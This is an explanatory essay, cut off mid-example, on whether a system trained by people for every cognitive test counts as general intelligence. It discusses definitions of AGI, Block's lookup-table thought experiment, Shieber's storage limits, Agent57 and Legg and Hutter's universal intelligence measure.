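# Does a system that passes every cognitive test, but was trained for them by people, count as general intelligence?

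## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with the breadth of human intellectual ability. Researchers roughly agree on this but disagree about whether the breadth lies in what a system can do or in what it can learn. On a *performance definition*, a system is generally intelligent if it does the full range of cognitive tasks as well as people do, however it gained that ability. On a *learning definition*, it is generally intelligent if it can acquire new skills about as widely and efficiently as people can.

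Both ideas are nearly as old as the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for systems that could do the work wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, now of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as a book title. Goertzel and his co-editor wanted, among other things, systems that could learn to solve problems they knew nothing about when they were built. For years the difference between the two ideas mattered little, because only people had a wide range of intellectual skills, and they acquired it by learning, but machines can acquire such a range in other ways. Since the public statements of September 2026 that AGI had arrived, it has mattered a good deal which definition a speaker has in mind.

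### A system that passes everything

Suppose engineers set out to build a system that matches people on every cognitive test. They work on one kind of task at a time, such as contract law, crosswords, geometry, or consoling a friend by letter. For each, they write a program or train the system on examples until it scores at the human level. Whenever someone finds a kind of task the system cannot do, the engineers add that too. Eventually, nobody can find a test on which an ordinary person does better.

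MIRI's *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a cruder version of this system. Its "Kludge AI" is a bundle of the best narrow programs of the day, superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. The essay denies that Kludge AI has general intelligence because it could not necessarily transfer learning from one domain to another or handle more or less arbitrary problems. Yet the same author leaned towards a performance test as a working definition of AGI, the "employment test" of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, which programs pass if they could automate economically important jobs. The two views are easy to reconcile only if no bundle of narrow programs could pass Nilsson's test. The author also expected an AGI to train itself in the skills it needed, whereas people trained the system imagined here.

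The *dependence objection* is the claim that passing every test is not enough if people had to program or train the system for each task. In steps:

1. A system is generally intelligent only if it can acquire new skills about as widely and efficiently as people can.
2. The imagined system has each of its skills because people programmed it or trained it for that kind of task.
3. A system can gain any number of skills in that way and still be unable to gain another without the same help.
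4. So a system could pass every cognitive test and be unable to acquire new skills for itself (from 2 and 3).
5. So passing every cognitive test is not enough for general intelligence (from 1 and 4).

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, holds a version of this view. The Decoder reports his position as being that a general system can work out a task it has never seen without help, and that training a system for many separate tasks does not make it general. ARC Prize, the foundation he helped to start, gives the reason in its *ARC-AGI Series*. Developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data or unlimited *priors* (what a system has built in or has learned before it meets a task). A high score may then measure "the developer's cleverness".

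Step 1 restates the learning definition, so anyone who holds a performance definition will reject it and the argument that depends on it. Step 3, that skills gained this way need not bring the ability to gain more, is harder to deny. ARC Prize maintains that researchers had to rebuild the programs that beat people at poker, chess and Go for each new game. That is an overstatement, since one algorithm, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go, but people had to set up a separate training run for each.

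Step 2 is about the system's past training, which settles less than it may seem to. A woman whose teachers drilled her in every subject she knows may still learn a new one by herself. The imagined system's need for engineers to supply its next skill, too, counts against it.

### How a language model learns

Most of the real systems in dispute are language models, and they learn in several quite different ways.

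A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. The *weights* are the numbers inside the calculation, and training means adjusting them. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the network predicts each next piece of a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program compares them with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuations more likely. The network learns grammar, facts and many skills that nobody listed beforehand.

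*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, and a person, another model or a checking program scores the attempts. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training is *human-directed* when people choose the tasks, supply the data or the scoring, and decide when the system has learned enough.

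Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. It works from its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, which holds the user's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own written reasoning. Learning a task from that text is called *in-context learning*. For example, a model given the rules of an invented card game and a few sample hands may play the game properly without any change to its weights. It loses the skill when the text leaves the window, unless the *harness* has saved some notes and puts them back later. The harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it may remember. *Continual learning* would be lasting learning that happens during use and that later learning can build on. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only in training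 or in context, and think that a truly adaptive system should retain new knowledge and skills over time.

All this makes it unclear whether "the system" means the trained model or the network design together with its training algorithm. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI* that the design and algorithm together are the fair comparison with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. In that sense, the learner behind a language model is very general, but people operate it. The trained model on its own can learn only within its context window. Someone impressed by the general learner may therefore not be disagreeing with someone disappointed by the trained model.

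### Five ways of depending on people

Step 2 of the objection, that people programmed or trained the system for each kind of task, covers only part of the help a system can get.

| What people supply | What the system does for itself |
|---|---|
| Answers: they write down the response to each situation | Finds the right entry |
| Task training: they pick a task and supply examples or scoring for it | Works out how to do that task |
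| General data: they supply a large body of material not aimed at any one task | Extracts skills that nobody specified |
| Explanation: they describe a task when it comes up | Turns the description into performance |
| Goals: they decide which tasks are worth doing | Everything after that decision |

The objection applies fully to written answers, because a programmer who has written a million replies has given the machine no means of producing the next one. It applies nearly as well to task training, though what a system learns from one task may help with another. It is less clear whether it applies to general data, which people gather before the task arises and not for that task. Only experiment can tell whether a model trained on such data can go on to learn more. A sceptic could reply that what looks like a new skill might be an old one, retrieved. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026)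 warns that, without an account of what learning requires, a system could satisfy a learning definition by merely simulating learning, drawing on very broad pretraining.

People who agree that learning is what matters still disagree about whether the learner can have things explained to it. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark made of small unfamiliar games, the player gets no instructions and is never told the objective. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) take nearly the opposite view in *Position: Levels of AGI*, where they count knowing when to ask a person for clarification or assistance among the prerequisites of generality. According to MIRI's essay, Goertzel once proposed a "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as human students do and earns a degree. He was ready to call such a robot an AGI, even though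 it would rely on its lecturers throughout.

His test suggests a position between the two camps. *Teachability in natural language* is the ability to learn a new task from ordinary explanation, correction and examples, as a pupil or a new employee does. If step 1 requires this ability, a language model that learns well in context already has at least some of it, and the remaining doubts are about how much it can learn this way and how long it retains what it learns.

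Depending on people for goals seems to be a different matter. A clerk who does only what the manager asks is no less intelligent for that. The ARC Prize Foundation partly disagrees, since it treats goal-setting as one of the four components of the "agentic intelligence" that its games test.

### Two readings of "every cognitive test"

"Every cognitive test" may mean a closed list, which is finite and known to the system's builders. It may instead mean an open list, which also includes tests of learning things nobody prepared for, such as a newly invented grammar or a particular office's filing system.

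The objection is strong if "every cognitive test" means a closed list. Builders with enough money and patience can train a system for each test on any finite list, and a perfect score then shows that they did. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party claiming to have built an AGI chooses the set.

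Step 4 contradicts itself if the tests are those on the open list. It describes a system that passes every test but cannot acquire new skills, and such a system would fail the tests of acquiring new skills. The builders also cannot train it for each of those tests in advance. Morris and colleagues think it impossible to list everything a sufficiently general intelligence could do, and infeasible to optimise a system beforehand for every use. They propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If a system keeps passing most of them, including the new ones, they would consider it general for practical purposes, because any undiscovered failures would be too peculiar to matter. Chollet's view allows the same conclusion. An online *Paper Summary* of his 2019 article quotes him denying that skill at any task demonstrates intelligence, except for a "meta-task" of acquiring skills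 across a broad range of tasks, which the open list includes.

Part of the objection still holds. A real examination is a finite sample of questions, and builders may have prepared for the type of question without having seen any of them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened to its own first two benchmarks, in which the test-taker must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The tasks used for scoring were secret, but a developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating the process until it has produced millions of practice tasks close to the secret ones. The foundation cites a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. The prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or its colour code, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the benchmark does. This shows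 that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, which is widely available on the web, but not that anyone used this training process, and the foundation leaves open whether the exposure was deliberate. Still, a test clearly needs a new kind of problem, as well as secret questions, to belong on the open list.

Passing every test may also leave open how efficiently a system learns. A system might master an unfamiliar game after ten thousand attempts where a person needs ten. Whether it passes depends on whether the test counts attempts. ARC-AGI-3 does, and scores players on the number of actions they take compared with people.

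### What the main definitions ask for

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is about performance and doesn't mention learning, but "highly autonomous" is ambiguous. If autonomy means doing a job without supervision, the imagined system may well qualify. If it also includes learning the job, a system that needs its makers to train it for every new occupation is not very autonomous, and the charter's definition already contains part of the dependence objection. OpenAI has not clarified which meaning it intends. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission of making AGI benefit humanity but doesn't define AGI.

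*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, and a score of 100% signifies AGI. This also appears to be a performance definition, but two of the abilities are solving novel problems that habit does not cover and continually learning and storing new information. A system that forgot what it had learned whenever its context window emptied could not reach 100%, however well it did in mathematics.

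The clearest definition based on learning is the ARC Prize Foundation's, under which an AGI can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It derives from the measure of intelligence that Chollet (2019) proposed, which rates a system by how efficiently it gains skills. The roboticist Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, requires AI that is not specialised for particular tasks and can learn as broad a range of them as a human. It does not require efficiency, so a machine that could learn anything a person can, but needed a thousand times the practice, would meet his definition but not the foundation's.

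Morris and colleagues combine the two approaches. They grade systems by performance, and their "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". They also insist on judging capabilities, not processes, so being trained by people doesn't count against a system, but being unable to learn does. It is unclear how much this inability matters, because they call learning new tasks a key prerequisite of generality but leave open whether a system must always pass the metacognitive tasks to earn its grade. Genewein and colleagues adopt the "Competent" level as their meaning of AGI, but they shorten it to median human level on most cognitive tasks, which no longer mentions the requirement to learn.

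Definitions based on learning also have critics. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) invokes the no-free-lunch results of learning theory, which show that every learning algorithm has the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all possible tasks, so a learner that does well on some must do badly on others. No learner is therefore general without qualification, but Shanahan and the ARC Prize Foundation require only the range of tasks that human beings can learn. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to that range, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Its objection is more to the word "general" than to learning, and the measure it prefers, speed of adaptation to new tasks, is itself a measure of learning. The paper also argues against performance definitions, on the ground that nobody with finite resources could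 build strong direct ability across such a vast set of tasks. If that is right, the imagined system could only pass a closed list of tests.

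## A machine whose every answer was written by programmers: Ned Block's thought experiment

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that depends on people as completely as possible, because they have written all its answers. He wanted to show, contrary to a common view, that even a perfect ability to pass the Turing test is not enough for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

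Block began by making the test harder to cheat, because human judges are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore dropped the judge's opinion from the performance definition he set out to refute. Under that definition, which covers only conversation, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that nobody happens to make.

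### How the machine works

Block's programmers prepare for a one-hour conversation. A person can type only so many words in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite. The programmers write one sensible reply to every sentence the judge might begin with. They then write a reply to everything the judge might type next, and continue until every possible conversation is an hour long. To keep the replies consistent, they write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

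The machine only finds the judge's sentence among the stored branches, prints the reply attached to it and waits for the next sentence. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it meets the definition because it can reply sensibly to anything.

Block argues that the machine isn't intelligent because its programmers did the thinking. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun for exactly that point in the conversation, and the others might praise that colleague for it. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because there is an intelligent person behind it, except that the programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything. He also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

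Block thinks a machine could have intelligence of its own even though people designed it. If engineers built a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would, in his view, belong to the machine, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child however hard the parents worked to produce it.

### How large the table would be

Block roughly estimated that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He started with the psychologist George Miller's figure of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, guessed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and assumed a hundred sentences per hour.

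A shorter test needs a smaller table. Suppose that the judge types twenty words a minute and that the programmers write only one reply to each thing the judge might type, so the number of branches depends only on the judge's words. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) estimates that English carries about five bits of information per word. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so there are roughly 2⁵ⁿ ordinary English texts of *n* words, and the table needs an entry for each.

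| Length of test | Judge's words | Entries in the table | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 | 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ | With twenty-word replies, stored at a terabit per cubic centimetre, a cube about 50 km on each side |
| 3 minutes | 60 | 2³⁰⁰, about 10⁹⁰ | One estimate of the number of bits the universe can hold, leaving out storage by gravity |
| 4 minutes | 80 | 2⁴⁰⁰, about 10¹²⁰ | The same estimate with gravity included |
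| 5 minutes | 100 | 2⁵⁰⁰, about 10¹⁵⁰ | 10³⁰ times as many entries as the universe can hold bits |

Changing the assumptions affects the result less than one might expect. With Block's lower guess of 10¹⁵ sensible sentences, the table would become too large for the universe at eight minutes of conversation instead of four. Leaving out half the conversations would save only one bit, enough to make each conversation a fifth of a word longer.

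Shieber calculated how long a conversation such a table could cover, assuming speech at 200 words a minute. Even with 10²⁰⁰ bits of storage, which he deliberately set far above what the universe could hold, the table would run out in less than a minute. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), his later paper, also accounts for the time a signal takes to cross such a large store. Because the machine has to fetch its replies while the judge is still there, the limit falls from about 37 seconds to 27. For a store one mile in radius with a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

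### What a passed test is evidence of

These figures do not yet show that a machine that passes isn't a table. Any actual conversation is one path through the tree, and a small machine could have stored that path. Shieber needs a way to generalize from the questions the judge asked to those the judge could have asked. He takes it from interactive proofs, a method in computer science in which a questioner uses repeated random challenges to verify a claim with a small, calculable chance of error.

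Suppose a judge picks *k* conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. If it could reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, the chance of doing this well would be below e^(−k/16), which is about one in 500 for a hundred conversations and one in 10²⁷ for a thousand. So the machine can almost certainly handle more than half. A lookup table that did so would need more than half of the entries in a complete table, and once the test lasts a few minutes, that many entries would not fit in the universe. The machine must therefore be producing its replies in some other way.

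The argument depends on the judge choosing the questions freely. Shieber points out that a demonstration can convince an audience when the questioner keeps to topics the machine was built to handle. Only someone who picked the questions can be sure they weren't chosen to suit the machine. A developer's published transcript is therefore weaker evidence, even if every word is genuine.

Turing may have had a similar answer in mind. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Jack Copeland found a reply to such machines in Turing's remarks for a 1952 radio broadcast. The reply rests on the practical limits of storage.

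Block had considered the size of the table in 1981 and thought it irrelevant, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, and one logically possible exception refutes the claim even if it is physically impossible. Shieber grants this. He concludes that passing the test is overwhelming evidence against memorisation, and he leaves open whether some other argument might defeat the test.

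The two positions are compatible, and both matter for AGI. If we always followed Morris and colleagues' rule of judging capabilities and not processes, we would count a sufficiently large table as generally intelligent. Adding tasks that go beyond typing would not solve this problem. Block argues that a robot's senses could deliver only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list those too.

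Defenders of a performance definition can accept this odd result and argue that nobody will ever build the machine. They can also require, as Daniel Dennett suggested to Block, that an intelligent system avoid an exponential explosion of search, a condition that would exclude the table. Block answered that this condition concerns what happens inside the system, so adding it gives up the claim that behaviour is enough. He is right about that, but Shieber's calculation shows that a long enough test can check the condition from outside.

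One of Block's two ideas for making the machine physically possible was that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, so that unlimited tape would fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

Block also proposed a hybrid that would combine a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. It would aim only to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions and get bored. Shieber's limit does not exclude the hybrid, but it implies that in any test of reasonable length the tricks would have to produce most of the replies. A machine that replies sensibly in 10¹⁵⁰ different conversations from a small store has to use the same material in many of them. Whether that amounts to intelligence depends on how the machine reuses the material,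 so the size calculation cannot settle the question.

Language models are also too small to store Block's table. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of sixteen bits each. If it used all that space as a table, with just one bit for each entry, it would run out of room after about the first nine words the judge typed. So the model does not get through a long conversation by looking up whole conversations, although it may well be reusing memorised pieces.

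### Teaching the table a game

The table also includes conversations in which the judge teaches the machine something. Suppose the judge invents a word game in which players take turns naming animals. Each name must begin with the last letter of the previous name, or with its first letter if the previous animal lays eggs. The judge starts with "heron" and the machine prints "newt". When the judge points out that herons lay eggs, the machine apologises, prints "horse" and makes no further mistakes. It seems to have learned a new game from an explanation and one correction.

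The machine has learned nothing from the lesson, during which only its place in the tree changes. The programmers had already written replies to every explanation that fits into an hour, including this one, and someone worked out the correct moves when writing that branch. They included the early mistake because Aunt Bertha would have made it.

So within a test of fixed length, a machine can imitate the ability to be taught in natural language, just as it can imitate conversation. This qualifies the claim that a system unable to learn must fail an open list of tests. Block's programmers have prepared for everything that can happen in an hour, so no test that short could expose their machine. A judge could expose it by coming back the next day to see whether it still knows the game, unless the programmers had allowed for a second day. The judge cannot insist on a test with no time limit because,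 as Block replies, people die and so could not pass one either.

Teaching a system an unfamiliar game is a good practical test. Explaining the game, answering questions about it and correcting a few moves takes perhaps two hundred words, and there are far more possible conversations of that length than any physical table could cover. If a real system learns the game, the remaining worry is that its builders trained it on very similar games.

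### Whether its origin or its workings are at fault

Block's remark that the intelligence belongs to the programmers sounds like a complaint about where the machine came from. Ada Lovelace made a similar complaint in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the Engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

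Turing replied to Lovelace in 1950. He granted only that the evidence she had gave her no reason to believe that such machines could think for themselves or learn. He argued that the Engine might still have had that ability, because it was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, a suitable program could make it imitate any digital machine that had the ability. He answered the related charge that a machine never does anything really new by saying that people can't be certain of their own originality either, since work they think is original may have grown from something they were taught. He added that machines often surprised him. People who know a fact don't immediately see everything that follows from it, he argued, so a programmer may know all the rules and still not know what the machine will do. The teacher of a machine that learns, such as the "child machine" he proposed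 to educate, would often have little idea of what was going on inside it.

Lovelace's description fits Block's machine almost perfectly. Turing's last points do not apply to it, because the programmers drew all the consequences beforehand and the machine draws none. It would still surprise the judge, and even a programmer who had not read a colleague's branches, so surprise is a poor sign of intelligence. Turing's reply does establish that a machine can get its rules from people and still do work of its own in applying them.

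In a footnote, Block changes his machine's origin but keeps its workings the same, which lets us test whether origin matters in itself. If a cosmic accident had produced the machine, with the same entries and no programmers to credit with the pun, it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. So when Block says elsewhere that the notion of intelligent behaviour must be partly about causes, the causes that matter are those that produce each reply, rather than those that brought the machine into existence.

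Donald Davidson imagined a similar accident that produces a person, whom he called Swampman. Lightning dissolves Davidson's body in a swamp and, by coincidence, a dead tree turns into an exact physical copy of him at the same moment. The copy walks home, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson held that it recognises no one and means nothing by the sounds it makes, because it has never met these people or learned these words. He therefore treated history as a requirement in itself.

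*Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* reports an objection to that view by Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who think it conflicts with Davidson's own theory of interpretation. According to that theory, an interpreter can work out what speakers mean by matching the sentences they hold true to their present surroundings, without knowing how they learned their words. An interpreter who met Swampman would therefore understand him. A requirement that speakers have had past contact with the world would have to come from elsewhere in Davidson's philosophy, and Lepore and Ludwig think it would undermine the interpreter's standpoint, which Davidson treats as basic.

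Even if Davidson is right, his point concerns meaning and memory, not the ability to learn. Swampman has a working copy of an adult brain, so he would learn the animal game as quickly as Davidson would have, though no one has ever taught him anything. Davidson accepted that an artificial creature could come to think, and that Swampman needed only time to acquire a history. If general intelligence is defined by the ability to learn, Swampman has it from the start or very soon afterwards.

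So a person with no past can still learn, which a table can't do even if nobody made it. This is a reason not to treat origin as a requirement for general intelligence. Credit does depend on history, so Jones deserves the credit for the pun whatever the machine can do. But the dependence objection is about an ability, and two systems that now work in exactly the same way have the same abilities.

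The objection still holds as a claim about evidence. If people supplied a system's skills one at a time, its test results can be explained without any ability to acquire more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good learner passes 90% of all tasks, while a merely well-prepared system passes 90% of the tasks its builders prepared it for and 5% of the rest. If the two seem equally likely at first, a pass on a prepared task doesn't help tell them apart, since both pass 90% of those. A pass on an unprepared task makes it 18 times as likely that the system is a good learner as that it is merely well prepared, and a second, independent pass makes it 324 times as likely. With enough passes on unprepared tasks, who trained the system and how no longer affect the verdict.

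To apply this to a real system, we need to know which tasks its builders prepared it for. Block's programmers would know because they wrote every answer, but the developers of a language model often don't, because they haven't read most of its training text.

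## An agent that beat the human benchmark in 57 Atari games, with one training run per game

DeepMind trained Agent57, a game-playing program it published in 2020, on 57 video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program beat the human benchmark in all of them, but each game needed its own training run. Agent57 is therefore a small, real version of the imagined system. It passes every test on a known, closed list because people trained it for each one.

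Researchers have used these games to test general competence since 2013. The games vary a good deal, and independent companies designed them, so researchers could not tailor them to their own programs. The usual scale sets random play at 0% and the human benchmark at 100%. Averages on this scale can mislead, as Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) show in *Agent57*. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, had a higher average than Agent57 (5,662% against 4,766%) but beat the human benchmark in only 51 games. MuZero reached 27,469% in *Beam Rider* but did no better than random play in *Venture*.

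### How Agent57 learns

Agent57 gets the picture on the screen and the points it scores, but no instructions. Its neural network estimates how much reward each joystick move will lead to. Agent57 usually makes the move with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring the estimates closer to the rewards that followed. Many copies of the game run at once and add to a shared store of experience.

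Earlier programs had failed at two kinds of game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player may have to make hundreds of moves before scoring anything, so a program that learns only from points has nothing to learn from until then. Agent57 adds a bonus for novelty. The bonus is larger when the screen differs from earlier ones in the current session, and larger still if similar screens have been rare since training began.

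The other difficulty is delayed reward. In *Skiing*, the player learns the result only at the bottom of the slope, where each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. To connect a gate missed early with that result, a program must give weight to distant rewards. If it discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, it looks ahead about 100 steps, or seven seconds of play. With a factor of 0.9999, it looks ahead about eleven minutes. An earlier program beat the human benchmark in *Skiing* with that setting, but the setting made it unstable across the full set of games.

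Agent57 trains 32 policies, or ways of playing, each with its own discount and its own weight on novelty, so it doesn't have to rely on one setting. A meta-controller tracks how many points each policy has recently earned and uses the successful ones more often, while still trying the others. Agent57 starts with the same settings in all 57 games and adjusts how it learns to suit each game.

People still directed this training. Unlike Block's programmers, the researchers neither wrote nor demonstrated any of the responses. Their knowledge of the games influenced the agent less directly, through its design. They knew where earlier programs had failed, chose ten "challenging" games and tested each design change on them.

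### How much practice it took

Agent57 passed the human benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames of play each. *Skiing* took the longest, at 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at the Atari's 60 frames a second. The human testers practiced for two hours, according to The Decoder.

| Player | Result | Play needed per game | Multiple of two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Set the benchmark | 2 hours | 1 |
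| Agent57 (2020) | Above it in 51 games | Up to 2.6 years | Up to 11,600 |
| Agent57 (2020) | Above it in *Skiing* | 41 years | 181,000 |
| MEME (2022) | Above it in all 57 games | Up to 75 days | Up to 900 |
| BBF (2023) | Above it on average | 2 hours | 1 |

*Skiing* was hard partly because the tester was so good. A perfect run would score only about 108% on the human scale.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, DeepMind's improvement on Agent57. MEME cut the total from 78 billion frames to 390 million. Agent57 used each stretch of play to train only the policy that had produced it, while MEME uses it to train all 32 policies and reuses stored experience more often. The reduction ranged from a factor of 9 in *Road Runner* to a factor of 721 in *Skiing*, which now took about three weeks of play.

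BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") comes from Google DeepMind and two research groups in Montreal. It had only two hours of play per game, the same as the human testers, and still beat them on average, but a high average can include complete failures on some games, as MuZero's did. Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a short test rewards researchers for concentrating on games where points are easy to find. They doubt that a program could solve some of the other games from scratch in that time.

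The human testers already knew about ladders, keys and falling objects from everyday life, and could guess what a skull on the screen meant. The multiples in the table compare only practice at the game and leave out what players already knew, so they overstate how much better people are at learning itself.

### Given a game it has not practised

Each of the 57 scores comes from a network playing the game it was trained on. A network trained on *Pong* would still produce joystick moves if it were given *Skiing*, but it learned its estimates from bats and a ball, so there is no reason to expect it to play better than chance. Further training on *Skiing* would help, but it would require the amount of training shown in the table and would probably make the network worse at *Pong*.

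Smaller changes than this have made trained programs lose. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) cites OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the team game *Dota 2* after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. The program could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

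The learning algorithm, by contrast, mastered 57 varied games from the same starting settings, and it would presumably master many other Atari games if someone ran it on them. A program could even replace the person who starts each run, by detecting an unfamiliar cartridge, starting training, and saving the finished network under the game's name. The combined system would acquire new skills without its makers, provided that it could read the score, which people have had to write code for in each game. Agent57's serious weaknesses are therefore that it learns very slowly, needs a score to learn from, and carries nothing over from one game to the next, rather than that someone has to start each run.

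Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) address the last of these weaknesses in *NitroGen* by training one network on 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games. In these videos, a small picture of the controller shows which buttons the player is pressing, so the network can learn to predict the presses from the screen. To test transfer, the researchers left one game out, trained on the rest, and then gave the network a limited amount of data from the missing game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on that data. Across different amounts of data, the earlier training raised the task completion rate by 10% on average. With 30 hours of data, the gain on one type of task reached 52%. These are relative gains, so 52% could mean completing 38 tasks in a hundred instead of 25.

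Some of what NitroGen has learned carries over to a new game, but it still needs a training run for that game. It also cannot learn while it plays. It chooses its next sixteen actions from a single frame, with no record of what happened before, because the researchers found that adding past frames did not help.

Other systems have played unfamiliar games without any further training. *IPR-1* (2025) kept a set of games out of every stage of training and varied the number of training games from tens to several hundred. Results on the unseen games improved steadily as that number grew, though by less and less. *Odysseus* (2026) used five levels of *Super Mario Land* to train a model that handles images and text. The model improved on that game's other levels and on *Super Mario Bros.*, which looks different. However, both games involve running and jumping past much the same hazards, which weakens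 the evidence. Chollet counts success on new levels of a familiar game as only "local" generalisation.

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a broader test, GameWorld, with 170 tasks in 34 games. It compared 18 combinations of model and interface with two human players. The models often made progress towards the goal without reaching it, even though the game paused while they worked out each move. So skills do transfer between games, but these specialised players do not yet learn a new game as a person does. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether general-purpose language models can.

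### Legg and Hutter: performance in every computable environment

Two formal measures of intelligence penalize different things, so they differ in how much Agent57's restriction to 57 games counts against it.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed dozens of informal definitions into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then took the widest range they could define:

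Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), with the sum running over every environment μ in E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything it has observed, done and received so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule that produces the agent's next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
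- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a fixed reference computer.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that follow Occam's razor by preferring simple explanations. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have equal, positive shares of a finite total.

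A specialist scores badly by this measure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does very well in one complicated environment with a tiny weight and badly nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only records which action has worked best after each observation, since that program can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. They add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still play well, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

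The 57 Atari networks would score no better, even with a switch that recognised each game and loaded the right weights. Many Atari cartridges held four kilobytes of program, or about 32,000 bits. Unless the games have far shorter descriptions, all 57 together add almost nothing to the sum. Agent57's learning algorithm would score higher if we counted it as the agent and let it keep training in each environment.

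Its slowness would still be a disadvantage. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses "up" or "down" each round and earns a reward if its choice differs from the last one. The reward halves every round. The first ten rounds carry 99.9% of the total, so an agent that notices the pattern later gains almost nothing from it.

However, the formula does not account for how the agent was developed. An agent that began with no knowledge gets the same score as one whose designers spent decades giving it useful knowledge, if the two now behave the same way.

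### Why an unlimited range demands learning

Another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows why nobody can train an agent beforehand for every environment. In each round, someone tosses two coins, and the player wins them by correctly guessing whether there will be zero, one or two heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. Now suppose the coins nearly always land heads in one version of the game and tails in another, and the two versions look the same before the first toss.

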